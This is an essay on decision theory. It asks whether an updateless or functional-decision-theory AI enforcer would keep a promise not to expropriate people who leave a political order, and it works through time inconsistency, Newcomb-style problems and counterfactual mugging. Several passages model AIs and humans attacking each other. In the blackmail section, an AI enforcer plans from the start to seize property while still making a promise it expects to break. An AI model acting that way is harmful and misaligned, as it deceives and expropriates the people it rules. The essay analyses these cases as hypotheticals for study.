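# Would an Updateless AI Enforcer Keep Its Promise Not to Expropriate Exiles?

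## The guarantee to those who leave, and why a ruler is tempted to break it

A guarantee against expropriation is a promise by whoever holds power not to seize what certain people own. Economists study when people have good reason to believe that a ruler will keep such a promise, even if the ruler would by then rather break it. They call this the problem of credible commitment. Decision theorists, who study rational choice, ask whether it can be rational for the ruler to keep the promise after it has brought all the benefits it ever will.

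The case of people who leave a political order raises both questions at once. Suppose one power dominates a society and an AI system, the enforcer, carries out its rules. Some people there want no part of the order. They could resist, which would harm everyone, or they could settle somewhere else. The power would much prefer them to go, so it promises not to seize what they own once they have left. This promise is the guarantee, and the people who leave, by choice or under pressure, are the exiles. The enforcer ultimately decides whether the guarantee is kept.

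The ruler is tempted to break the guarantee because its benefit comes early, when the exiles leave without a fight. Afterwards, keeping the guarantee means forgoing land, machines or money that the ruler could use, for as long as the exiles hold them. By then the exiles have given up their main bargaining chip, the ability to make trouble at home.

### The exile game

Published work on commitment does not seem to cover this exact case, so a small game with made-up numbers illustrates it here. The exiles move first and either resist or leave. If they leave, the enforcer either keeps the guarantee or seizes their property. The payoffs measure how good each outcome is for each side.

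| Outcome | Enforcer | Exiles |
|---|---|---|
| The exiles resist | 0 | 30 |
| The exiles leave and the enforcer keeps the guarantee | 100 | 100 |
| The exiles leave and the enforcer seizes | 110 | 0 |

Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction. They start with the last decision, work out what the player making it would do, and use that answer to analyze the decision before it. Here the enforcer decides last. Once the exiles have left, it gets 110 by seizing and 100 by keeping the guarantee, so it seizes. The exiles can predict this before deciding whether to leave. They would get 0 by leaving and 30 by resisting, so they resist. The enforcer ends with 0 and the exiles with 30, although each would have received 100 if the exiles had left and the enforcer had kept the guarantee.

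The exiles would have left if they had thought the guarantee had more than a 30 per cent chance of holding. At an even chance, for example, the expected value of leaving, which is the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities, would have been half of 100, or 50. But according to the backward argument, the chance is zero.

### Time inconsistency

Economists call this pattern time inconsistency, meaning that the plan that is best at the outset is one the planner will later have reason to drop. The classic source is Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), which helped earn them the 2004 Nobel Prize in economics, according to Money and Banking's *Time Consistency*. In one of their examples, the best outcome is that nobody builds on a flood plain. But if houses do go up, the government's best response is to pay for dams and levees. People know this,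 so they build, and the government pays. Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, it is efficient to let everyone use it freely, but if a government always did so, there would soon be fewer inventions.

The mathematics shows exactly what goes missing. In the two-period version, a policymaker chooses π₁ and then π₂, private people choose x₁ and then x₂, and S measures how well society does. Because people look ahead, their first decision depends on the policy they expect in the second period. Write X₁ and X₂ for the rules that link people's decisions to policy. When the second period arrives, x₁ is already history, and a policymaker who does what is best from there sets π₂ so that

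∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) = 0.

The best plan, seen from the start, must also count a further term on the left-hand side:

(∂X₁/∂π₂) × [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)].

This is the effect of the later policy on the earlier decision, multiplied by how much that earlier decision matters. Unless either factor is zero, choosing well at each moment gives a worse result than the best plan. In the exile game, π₂ is the choice between keeping the guarantee and seizing the exiles' property, and x₁ is the choice between leaving and resisting. These choices are all-or-nothing, so there is nothing to differentiate, but the enforcer similarly neglects the fact that whether anyone leaves depends on what they expect it to do.

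Kydland and Prescott call a policy "consistent" if each step is the best one given what has already happened and given that later steps will be chosen the same way. In the exile game, the consistent policy is to seize. This problem arises even though their policymaker takes the whole future into account, because no mechanism makes tomorrow's policymaker weigh how its policy affects what people decide today.

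The temptation does not require greed either. Stokey (2003) remarks in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that complaints about a greedy despot are easy to understand, but the 1977 result was surprising because things go wrong even in a society of identical households. The exile game is a harsher case, because the enforcer gains directly from what the exiles lose. It is closer to an example near the end of Kydland and Prescott's article, in which a majority of workers who control policy might rationally want a constitution that limits their own power to expropriate capitalists. People save more when they expect to keep their savings, and the extra capital raises wages.

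### Two theories of rational choice, one answer

Perhaps the enforcer in this game has too crude an idea of rationality. Decision theorists offer two main alternatives, causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT). Gallow's *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News* describes an agent who follows CDT as doing its best to improve the world it finds itself in, and one who follows EDT as giving itself good news about the world. Both agents maximise expected value, but they weight outcomes by different probabilities. CDT uses the probability that an act would bring an outcome about, and EDT uses the probability of the outcome given that the agent performs the act.

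The standard case in which EDT and CDT disagree is Newcomb's problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out in detail. An agent may take a closed box, or take both that box and a clear one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the agent would take both. Suppose the predictor is right 99 times in 100. EDT recommends taking only the closed box, because that choice is strong evidence that the $1 million is there, and its expected value is $990,000, against $11,000 for taking both. CDT recommends taking both, because the choice can't change what is in the closed box, and the clear box adds $1,000 either way.

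It might look as if EDT could rescue the guarantee, since keeping it would be good news about what the exiles had predicted and therefore about whether they left. But the enforcer makes its choice after watching them go. The probability that they left is 1 whichever act it performs, so neither act carries any further news on that point. Seizing is worth 110 and keeping is worth 100, by EDT as much as by CDT. (An EDT enforcer might hesitate if its own act were evidence about something else it cared about, such as how similar enforcers elsewhere treat people it wants to protect. The game contains nothing of the kind.)

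Both theories, in their usual form, are updateful, meaning that the agent rates each act using probabilities it has revised in light of everything it has seen so far. An agent could instead rate policies. A policy is a complete rule stating what to do after each possible observation, for instance "if they leave, keep the guarantee". A prior is the set of probabilities an agent assigns before it makes the observations in question. If the exiles can foresee the enforcer's policy, then by the prior a policy of keeping the guarantee is worth 100 and a policy of seizing is worth 0. Updateless and functional decision theory build on that comparison, but it does not affect an updateful enforcer's choice once the exiles are over the border.

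### Seeing it coming

A clever enforcer would notice all this in advance, but whether noticing helps depends on how it plans. The usual illustration, found in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, is Ulysses approaching the sirens. A naive Ulysses sails by untied because the best plan is to hear the song and then continue home. He overlooks that he will stay once he hears it. A sophisticated Ulysses predicts what he will do at each later point, rules out the plans he would not follow, and picks the best of the rest, so he has the crew tie him to the mast. Sophisticated choice is in effect backward induction with one's later self as the other player, and *Decision Theory* treats it as the approach that rational agents take.

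A naive enforcer would sincerely offer the guarantee and then break it. A sophisticated enforcer foresees that it would seize the exiles' property, so it does not count the outcome worth 100 among those it can reach. It adopts only plans that it will carry out, which makes its conduct consistent over time, but it still gets 0 because the exiles can also foresee the seizure and stay put. Ulysses kept to his plan by having himself tied to a mast. Whether the enforcer can bind itself in a similar way is a separate question.

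Another difference is that the sirens change what Ulysses wants, whereas the enforcer ranks 110 above 100 both before and after the exiles leave. In this respect, Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) discusses, is a closer parallel. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon that would make you ill for a day. You receive the money before it is time to drink, so drinking will gain you nothing by then. Because you know this in advance, you may be unable to form the intention. As with the guarantee, the benefit comes before the sacrifice. But the exiles need more than the sincere intention the billionaire pays for. They care about what the enforcer will actually do, so a resolution it later abandons is of no use to them.

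Some philosophers favour resolute choice, on which an agent sticks to the plan that was best at the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the objection that choosing against one's overall preference "would seem to defy the very notion of preference". If an agent cares about keeping its word, that concern belongs in the payoffs. An enforcer that valued honouring its promises at more than 10 would keep the guarantee without resolute choice, but the changed payoffs would make it a different game.

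### Promises that only cost the promisor

The closest published discussion concerns promises in the opposite direction, from humans to AIs. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) ask which legal rights would give humans and AIs with conflicting goals a reason not to attack each other. In their basic model, each side gets 3,000 if neither attacks and 1,000 if both do. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets 0. Each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, so both attack.

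Suppose humans promise AIs some minimal protection, such as a right not to be deleted, while still making them work mostly for human ends. Salib and Goldstein think this would probably fail to keep the peace, partly because its success depends on the particular payoffs. The protection has to leave the AIs with more than the 1,000 they could get by fighting, and the humans with more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone. In the model it does both, since an AI that goes along with the arrangement gets 1,500 and the humans get 3,500. But if a lone attack yielded 3,999 instead of 5,000, no split could meet both conditions.

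Their other reason is credibility, which bears directly on the exiles. The protection takes from the humans whatever it gives the AIs, so the more generous it is, the more the humans lose by honouring it. The AIs can see this, and if they expect the humans to withdraw the protection eventually, they have reason to attack first. The humans then have reason to forestall them, and both sides are back at 1,000.

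The argument carries over well with the roles reversed. The exile bargain benefits both sides overall, as the protected peace does in the model. But when the time comes to honor the guarantee, the enforcer loses 10 by doing so and gets nothing in return. The enforcer may be even harder to trust, because Salib and Goldstein assume that law constrains people at least in the short run. They also point out that two parties cannot credibly contract not to destroy the institutions that enforce contracts. The exiles have no independent institution to begin with, since the enforcer itself would hear their complaints.

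### Why dominance weakens the usual remedies

Ordinary promisors often keep promises they would gain by breaking, usually because they will need the other party again, others are watching, or the victim can retaliate. Any of these reasons can outweigh a temptation of 10, but they all depend on the promisor needing or fearing somebody.

Salib and Goldstein favour repeated dealing as the remedy. They propose giving AIs rights to make contracts, hold property and sue, so that AIs and humans can trade. If each exchange is worth 3 to each party, then after 1,667 exchanges each has gained more from peace than the 5,000 available from a single attack. Exiles who kept trading with the ruler they had left would have some of the same protection, but only while they had something to offer. Salib and Goldstein accept that a very powerful AI might need nothing from humans, and that trade in resources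 alone keeps the peace only until the resources have changed hands. But they argue that human labour could stay valuable for a long time even to AIs that are better at everything, because an AI's time may be worth more on other tasks. This counts in the exiles' favour, although it gives less protection to those who do no useful work.

Reputation can give the enforcer a strong reason to keep its promise. Suppose a second group may later face the same choice, and will resist if it has seen the enforcer break its word. If the enforcer gains 10 by seizing now but loses 100 when the second group resists, a greater than one-in-ten chance that such a group will appear is enough to deter it. But if everyone knows which group will be last, the enforcer has no reason to keep its promise to that group. The last group will therefore resist however the enforcer treated the group before it, so the enforcer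 has no reason to keep its promise to that earlier group either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. Salib and Goldstein's trading peace likewise requires a game with no fixed final round. The more complete a power's control, the easier it is to foresee the last group that could cause it trouble. Such a power may also control what later groups hear about earlier ones, or be so strong that it would lose far less than 100 if they resisted.

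Retaliation works only if the exiles can inflict a loss of more than 10 and the enforcer can't prevent it. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each side has good reason to make its attack permanent, because an opponent that survives can regroup and strike back. An enforcer that had decided to expropriate the exiles would have the same reason to take everything, including whatever they might use to respond. It would also have a reason to act early if it expected them to grow stronger in their new home. A foreign protector with real military or economic power would change the enforcer's calculation, but an enforcer that has to take such a protector into account is not fully dominant.

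## The case that choosing a whole policy keeps the promise

Trade, reputation and retaliation protect the exiles only by making seizure a net loss for the enforcer. Some decision theorists think an enforcer could keep the guarantee without any of them, in the exile game as it stands, if it used a different decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make advanced AI safe, give the fullest statement of this view in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). They propose functional decision theory (FDT), which tells an agent to choose the output of its decision procedure rather than a single physical act. The agent should pick the best output, counting everything that depends on it, including other people's predictions of it. A close relative, updateless decision theory (UDT), tells an agent to follow the policy with the highest expected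 value by its prior, even after it has observed which case is actual.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the theory with a problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit that has nearly the same structure as the exile game. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers a ride to the city in exchange for $1,000, which the agent must withdraw there. The driver can't enforce payment once they arrive, but can detect lies with 99 per cent accuracy. For the agent, death would be as bad as losing $1,000,000.

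An agent whose policy is to pay can honestly say so. With probability 0.99 the driver believes it, and it lives and pays $1,000. With probability 0.01 the driver wrongly takes it for a liar and leaves. The policy is therefore worth

0.99 × (−1,000) + 0.01 × (−1,000,000) = −10,990.

An agent whose policy is to refuse once it is safe has to lie in the desert. The driver catches the lie with probability 0.99, and otherwise the agent gets a free ride, so this policy is worth

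0.99 × (−1,000,000) + 0.01 × 0 = −990,000.

CDT and EDT agents nevertheless refuse, for the same reasons that lead them to seize in the exile game. Once in the city, they know they have survived, and paying would only cost them $1,000. Both can foresee this while still in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver almost always leaves them there. An FDT agent at the cash machine considers what would follow if its procedure produced the answer "refuse" in exactly this situation. The driver would very probably have predicted the refusal and left the agent to die, so the agent pays.

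In *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, Yudkowsky makes both the driver and the traveller purely selfish, so the traveller's honesty can't explain the payment. He also notes that paying may still be the better policy when the driver is only fairly good at reading faces. With the figures above, an accuracy of 51 per cent would be enough.

The exiles are in the driver's position. Their peaceful departure, worth 100 to the enforcer, corresponds to the ride, and the 10 that the enforcer gives up by leaving their property alone corresponds to the fare.

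### Subjunctive dependence

The driver decides before the traveller pays, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the payment can still matter to that decision. They compare the situation to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. If one shows 7336, you can be fairly sure that the other does too, although neither affects the other. They say that two systems that compute the same function "subjunctively depend" on it, meaning that both would behave differently if the function had a different output. A predictor with an accurate model of an agent is related to the agent in the same way. Errors in the model weaken this link but don't remove it.

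Ordinary correlation isn't enough for FDT. If both calculators happen to be pink, you would learn nothing about one by repainting the other. The same distinction matters in the smoking lesion, a standard imaginary case in which smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people enjoy smoking and also gives them cancer. Under EDT in its usual form, people shouldn't smoke, because smoking would be evidence of the lesion. Under both FDT and CDT, they should smoke, since the lesion does not model anyone's reasoning and would be there regardless. Under FDT, then, agents should take account of processes that track what their decision procedure does, rather than try to produce good news in general.

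Exiles who study the enforcer's code or past rulings and predict what it would do after they left are running a rough copy of its procedure, so their decision to leave depends subjunctively on its choice. If a drought had driven them out instead, their leaving would not depend on that choice, and FDT would give the enforcer no reason to spare their property.

### The formula

FDT looks much like CDT when the two stand side by side. In simplified notation, each theory picks the act *a* that maximises an expected value:

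CDT: E[ V | do(Act = a), Obs = x ]

FDT: E[ V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a) ]

V is the value of the outcome, and x is what the agent has observed. P is the agent's set of probabilities, and G is a graph whose arrows show what depends on what. The "do" operation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. It sets one variable by hand, recalculates everything the arrows lead to from that variable, and leaves the rest unchanged. FDT(P, G, x) inside the brackets is a variable in the agent's model that stands for whatever the agent's procedure outputs after observing x.

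Suppose the exiles forecast the enforcer's conduct correctly 99 times in 100 and act on the forecast, and the enforcer now observes that they have left. In its graph, arrows run from its output for that observation to its own conduct and to the exiles' forecast, and from the forecast to whether they leave. If the enforcer sets the output to "keep", the exiles foresee this with probability 0.99 and leave, which gives the enforcer 100. Otherwise they resist and it gets 0, so its expected payoff is 99. If it sets the output to "seize", the exiles foresee this with probability 0.99 and resist. They leave and lose their property with probability 0.01, which gives the enforcer 110, so its expected payoff is 1.1. The enforcer therefore keeps the guarantee.

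Yudkowsky and Soares identify two differences between FDT and CDT. The first is that a CDT agent intervenes on its physical act, whereas an FDT agent intervenes on the output of its procedure. The second is how the agent uses observations. A CDT enforcer holds "they have left" fixed while it compares 110 with 100. An FDT enforcer uses the observation to select which output to intervene on, in this case the one for "they have left" rather than, say, the one for "they are resisting". In the hypothetical where that output is "seize", the exiles mostly never leave, even though the enforcer can see that they did.

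The same thing happens in a version of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in the second box only if it predicted that the agent, on seeing the million, would leave the $1,000 in the first box. The agent sees the million. A CDT or EDT agent takes both boxes, because that yields $1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, an FDT agent calculates an expected $990,010 from taking only the second box and $11,000 from taking both, so it takes only the second.

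An agent that reasons this way doesn't need to believe it can send signals into the past. Yudkowsky and Soares treat hypotheticals as tools, like notes on scratch paper, separate from beliefs about what has happened. The FDT enforcer knows that the exiles are gone and that seizing their land would not bring them back.

The formula needs a correct graph, however. Pearl explained how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares have no such method for subjunctive dependence and call this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT. Another problem is that a procedure's output on a given input is a mathematical fact, so supposing a different output means supposing something impossible. They admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of such reasoning. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) tries to capture some of FDT's core intuitions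 without such reasoning, by having agents treat their own actions as evidence about others who work in similar ways. In the exile game the graph is given, so the theory is easier to apply there than it would be to a real enforcer.

### Wei Dai's updateless theory

Wei Dai had reached a similar position some years earlier by thinking about programs. In 2009 people knew that Yudkowsky had a "timeless" decision theory that he had not published. Dai (2009) did not expect it to appear soon, and in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, he assembled an alternative from ideas discussed there. Yudkowsky (2010) set out his theory the next year in *Timeless Decision Theory*, and it became the forerunner of FDT.

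Dai asks readers to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, S, which takes an input X containing all its memories and sensory data and returns an output Y. The world is also a program that runs S at various points, though the AI may not know which of several programs it is. For each possible Y, S estimates how probable each history of the world would be if it returned Y on input X. It multiplies each probability by the value of that history, adds up the results, and returns the Y with the highest total.

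The exile game fits this form. The world program first has the exiles estimate what S returns on the input "they have left". If their estimate is "keep", they leave, and the program then runs S on that input. The choice of Y affects both the exiles' estimate and the result of that run, and the algorithm counts both effects.

The algorithm never revises its probabilities in light of X to throw out the histories in which the exiles resist, which is why it was later called "updateless". An updateless agent still responds to evidence. In one of Dai's examples, an AI watches someone draw balls from an urn that holds five red and five white ones. Before each draw, it states the chance of red and is scored for accuracy. Its best answer is always the share of red among the remaining balls, which is the same answer ordinary updating gives. An updateless enforcer can respond to a bad harvest or a troop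 movement as sensibly as any other. It acts differently from an updateful one when what it would do in one situation affects which situations arise, or what happens in them.

Dai later improved the theory, and McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, gives both versions in symbols. The original, UDT1, receives X and returns the Y that maximises

EU(Y, given X) = Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E).

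The sum runs over the possible histories E, and U(E) is the value of each. M(X, Y, E) is the probability that E would be the actual history if the algorithm returned Y on input X. Dai calls M a "mathematical intuition" and leaves open how it works. The improved version, UDT1.1, starts calculating before it looks at its input. It compares complete maps from inputs to outputs, which are policies, and finds the map f* with the highest value of

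EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E).

Only then does it take its input X, look up what f* prescribes, and return f*(X).

This matters when the value of one output depends on the others. Suppose copies of the enforcer guard a northern and a southern border, and nobody will leave unless both copies would keep the guarantee. If the northern copy considers only its own output and expects the southern one to seize, it sees no gain in keeping the guarantee, and the southern copy may think the same about the northern one. An algorithm that compares whole maps will choose to keep the guarantee at both borders. In the plain exile game, with one enforcer and one observation that calls for a decision, both versions keep the guarantee. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer a version of FDT in which the agent chooses a policy, and they describe the agent as choosing an act only to simplify the exposition.

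*Updateless Decision Theory*, LessWrong's reference entry, presents the theory as a solution to dynamic inconsistency, a close relative of the time inconsistency that Kydland and Prescott described. UDT1.1 accounts for the effect of later policy on earlier decisions when it chooses its policy, f*, and it never recalculates from a later point. It therefore still follows the plan that was best at the outset after the exiles have gone.

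### Changing what the enforcer chooses, and what it holds fixed

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) shows that an enforcer would need to do more than choose rules instead of acts to keep its promise. The paper's diagrams add nodes to an ordinary causal graph for the mechanisms behind events. One node represents what the agent does, and another represents the decision rule that produces it. A predictor responds to the rule, so an arrow runs from the rule to the prediction as well as to the act.

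They argue that to act as it would have wanted to bind itself to act, an agent must both choose its decision rule and stop conditioning on what it has observed. In the exile game, if the enforcer chooses a rule while holding fixed that the exiles have left, "keep" yields 100 and "seize" yields 110, because the calculation no longer includes the rule's effect on their departure. If it instead chooses an act, as in CDT, without conditioning on their departure, intervening on the act cuts the arrow that comes from the rule. The exiles then leave with some probability p whatever the enforcer does, so keeping is worth 100p and seizing 110p. The enforcer compares 99 for keeping with 1.1 for seizing only if it makes both changes.

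MacDermott and colleagues call the combination updatelessness. An agent can weigh a choice in the evidential, causal or functional way, the last of which traces logical consequences as well as physical effects. Each can be used with or without updatelessness, which makes six theories. The table gives their recommendations in the transparent Newcomb problem and in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

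| Theory | Transparent Newcomb | Prisoner's dilemma with a copy |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | Take both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Take both boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | Take both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | Take one box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | Take one box | Defect |
| FDT | Take one box | Cooperate |

All three updateless theories recommend taking one box, and the same reasoning leads an enforcer using any of them to keep the guarantee in the exile game. The enforcer may therefore not need FDT's unfinished account of logical dependence. If the exiles examine the enforcer itself, its rule is a physical cause of their forecast, and updateless CDT takes that into account. If they can examine only an identical copy in another country, an updateless CDT enforcer would break the guarantee, because it would regard the copy's rule, and therefore the exiles' forecast, as beyond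 its influence. It defects against its twin for the same reason. An enforcer using FDT or updateless EDT would still keep the guarantee, and MacDermott and colleagues think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT.

Yudkowsky writes that a timeless agent pays the driver even without being updateless, which appears to contradict the table. But the two agents hold different things fixed. His timeless agent imagines that if it were going to refuse, it would have died in the desert, so its rescue varies with its choice. The updateful FDT agent in the table conditions on the box being full, so it can't treat the box's contents as varying with its choice. Either way, an enforcer will spare the exiles' property only if the hypotheticals it compares include some in which the exiles never left.

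### Why its holders call this rational

When the enforcer decides whether to keep its promise, it could take another 10. Yudkowsky and Soares defend giving that up mainly on the grounds that agents who follow FDT get more of what they want. For example, a predictor who understands the theories will nearly always leave the transparent box empty for CDT and EDT agents and fill it for FDT agents. It seems strange to them to call some other theory the rational one if you would be glad to hear that your daughter followed FDT, because she would do better in life.

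Causal decision theorists have traditionally answered that such problems only reward irrationality. Anybody can invent a predictor who pays people for choosing whichever option comes first in the alphabet, but that doesn't make it rational to choose alphabetically. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a problem is unfair when it rewards agents for how they decide. Newcomb's predictor responds only to what they will do. The exile game is also fair by this standard, because the exiles care only whether the enforcer will take their property.

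Another argument for seizing is that it dominates keeping the promise, because it always yields 10 more when everything else is held fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that decision theories differ on what to hold fixed. They compare varying the enforcer's choice while holding an accurate forecast of it constant to imagining that a working calculator gives a different sum while arithmetic stays the same. Their version of dominance lets the forecast vary with the choice, and by that standard an FDT agent never takes a dominated option.

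The strength of the argument from utility depends on what counts as doing well. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that decision theorists often declare one theory better than another without defining good performance. Yudkowsky and Soares measure performance by the utility an agent would get on average if it faced the same problem repeatedly, but they concede that they have no formal test of fairness and no general metric for comparing theories. A critic can also accept that the FDT enforcer ends up richer and still deny that sparing the exiles is rational once they have left. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026), for instance, maintains that CDT is right about the standard Newcomb problem.

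The argument from the value of information rests on a common principle in economics, that a rational agent should never expect to be worse off for learning something. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that an EDT agent facing the transparent boxes would pay for a blindfold. So would an EDT enforcer. If it had to decide without knowing whether the exiles had left, it would keep the guarantee, because keeping it would be evidence that they had forecast this. If their forecasts were 99 per cent accurate, it could expect 99. If it can see them leave, it will seize, they will probably foresee this, and it can expect only 1.1. It would therefore give up as much as 97.9 to remain ignorant, provided the exiles knew about the blindfold. An FDT enforcer expects 99 with or without one. The argument doesn't count against CDT in this game, because a CDT enforcer would seize blindfolded or not. Yudkowsky and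 Soares think that this argument and the argument from precommitment both get their force from the argument from utility.

*Coherent Care*, an essay on LessWrong, rejects the idea that the two sides are answering different questions, one about the best act and the other about the best policy. It argues that an agent is essentially a collection of related decisions with a continuity of purpose. If so, offering the guarantee and honouring it are parts of one agent's conduct, and it would be a mistake to judge the second on its own.

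### How well the exiles must predict

Everything so far has relied on an accurate forecast. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, call it a common misconception that these problems need a perfect predictor. They give the example of programmers who can foresee with 90 per cent accuracy whether their AI will cooperate with them. If the exiles could forecast equally well, the enforcer would average 90 from a policy of keeping its promise and 11 from a policy of seizing.

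More generally, let q be the probability that the exiles forecast correctly, whichever policy the enforcer has. They leave if they forecast that it will keep the guarantee and resist if they forecast that it will seize. A policy of keeping is then worth 100q, and a policy of seizing is worth 110(1 − q), because it pays only when the forecast is wrong. Keeping is better when

100q > 110(1 − q), which means q > 110/210, or about 0.524.

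So forecasts only slightly better than a coin toss would do, but that is because the property is worth so little to the enforcer. If seizing it adds t to the enforcer's payoff instead of 10, keeping is better when

q > (100 + t)/(200 + t).

| Extra gain from seizing (t) | Accuracy above which keeping is better |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.524 |
| 100 | 0.667 |
| 1,000 | 0.917 |
| 9,800 | 0.990 |

The last row also means that exiles who are right 99 times in 100 can rely on the policy against any temptation below 9,800, which is 98 times what their peaceful departure is worth to the enforcer. At 90 per cent accuracy, the limit is 800. Each reduction in the error rate raises the limit considerably, but how accurate real exiles could be is a separate question.

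The lowest threshold is somewhat generous, because it assumes that the exiles act on their forecast even when it is poor. In the original game they leave whenever they give the guarantee more than a 30 per cent chance of being kept. Exiles who start at even odds and then forecast seizure, using a method that is right 60 per cent of the time, still give the guarantee a 40 per cent chance, so they leave anyway. Since they leave whatever the enforcer's policy is, seizing becomes the better policy. For exiles like these, keeping the promise is the better policy only if the forecasting method is right more than 70 per cent of the time.

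Computer programs can already make this kind of choice in very simple settings. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* describes a learning agent that guards against the worst case across a range of possible environments.

In that 2026 paper, the agent faced Newcomb's problem with $1 in the clear box and a possible $10 in the closed one. The predictor read the agent's policy with an accuracy that ranged from 50 to 100 per cent. With those payoffs, taking one box is the better policy above 55 per cent accuracy. The agent consistently selected the best policy, but it had full information about the rewards, which a real enforcer would not have.

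The enforcer needs no moral regard for promises or for the exiles. It keeps the guarantee because a policy of keeping it benefits the enforcer more than a policy of seizing. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that some philosophers would pay the driver in Parfit's problem yet take both transparent boxes partly for moral reasons, since cheating the driver means betraying someone who saved your life. FDT gives the same advice in both cases, for reasons that don't depend on the betrayal.

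The same self-interest can also lead the enforcer to seize the exiles' property. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who threatens to cause $1,000,000 of damage unless the agent pays $1,000, and who makes the threat only after predicting that the agent will pay. If the blackmailer wrongly predicts payment 0.09 per cent of the time, a policy of refusing costs $900 on average, so the FDT agent refuses. Once the error rate passes 0.1 per cent, refusing costs more than $1,000 on average and the agent pays. An FDT enforcer would decide whether to keep its promise in the same way. Suppose the exiles predict its choice correctly 99 times in 100, but their property is worth an extra 20,000 to it. A policy of keeping the promise is worth 99 and one of seizing the property is worth 201. The enforcer would plan to seize from the start, and if it lost nothing by making the promise, it would still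 make it, hoping that these exiles were the one group in a hundred to believe it.

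## Counterfactual mugging and promises that bring the enforcer nothing

Parfit's hitchhiker is already safe in the city when he has to pay the fare. Likewise, the enforcer in the exile game gets a peaceful departure before it has to leave the exiles' property alone. A promise is harder to defend if keeping it requires a sacrifice and the promisor has received nothing in return and never will. Nesov (2009) constructed a pure example in *Counterfactual Mugging*.

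Omega is an imaginary being that never lies and can predict what anyone would do in any situation. It tells you that it has just tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, so it is asking you for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would hand over the $100 on tails. You knew nothing of this before the toss, and you will never meet Omega again.

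Seen from before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × 10,000 + 0.5 × (−100) = 4,950

dollars, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. But the coin has landed, and if you pay now you will simply be $100 poorer. Nesov also closes off a tempting escape, which is to suppose that another version of you is collecting the money in some parallel branch of the universe. The coin is deterministic, so it lands tails in practically every branch there is.

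According to LessWrong's entry on the problem, CDT and EDT both recommend refusing to pay. UDT recommends paying even after the coin has landed tails, because a policy of paying had an expected value of $4,950 before the toss.

### Two blocs that could each have won

The exile game needs some changes to have this structure. Suppose two blocs, each with its own AI, compete for dominance with equal chances of winning. The winner's AI becomes the enforcer. The losers can no longer fight, so they must go into exile whatever the enforcer intends, and their departure is therefore not a benefit of the guarantee.

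Seizing the losers' property would bring the enforcer 10. To a bloc that has lost, keeping its property is worth 100, since it has little else. During the contest each AI could read the other's design, and each would let a beaten rival leave with its property only if it predicted that the rival would have done the same. Compared with a policy of seizing, a policy of honouring the guarantee costs a bloc 10 if it wins and saves it 100 if it loses. Before the contest it is worth

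0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 100 = 45.

If a bloc's prior probability of winning is p, the policy is worth 100(1 − p) − 10p. This is positive only when p is below 100/110, or about 0.909.

| Prior probability of winning | Value of a policy of honouring |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 45 |
| 0.80 | 12 |
| 0.90 | 1 |
| 0.95 | −4.5 |
| 0.99 | −8.9 |

An enforcer that was always nearly sure to win therefore has no reason of this kind to spare anyone. The people who most need the guarantee, such as a few dissidents who never had any chance of ruling, can't appeal to what they would have done in the enforcer's place. In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Soares dismisses as a confusion the similar hope that an AI that cared only about something as pointless as making paperclips might leave humanity a few stars on game-theoretic grounds.

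The bargain also requires that property matter more to the losers than to the winner. If it were worth 10 to both, honouring the guarantee would benefit only a bloc with less than an even chance of winning, and the two blocs can't both be in that position. The rival's mercy must also depend on the enforcer's. If the rival would have spared or robbed the enforcer's bloc regardless, the enforcer loses 10 by honouring the guarantee and gains nothing. The rival need not be a perfect predictor. At even odds, honouring is the better policy if the rival would have read the enforcer correctly more than 55 per cent of the time. Two AIs that would each show mercy only to the merciful could also both seize, with each correctly predicting the other, so the figure of 45 holds only if they settle on mutual mercy.

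### The case for paying

If you had known about Omega's game in advance, you could have signed a contract that made you forfeit $1,000 for refusing to pay. According to LessWrong, people generally agree that anyone who can bind themselves beforehand should do so, and disagree only about what to do if they didn't. Those who would pay see no reason why the right choice should depend on whether you happened to get the chance to sign. For them, it is enough that you would have agreed, on terms you still think were excellent.

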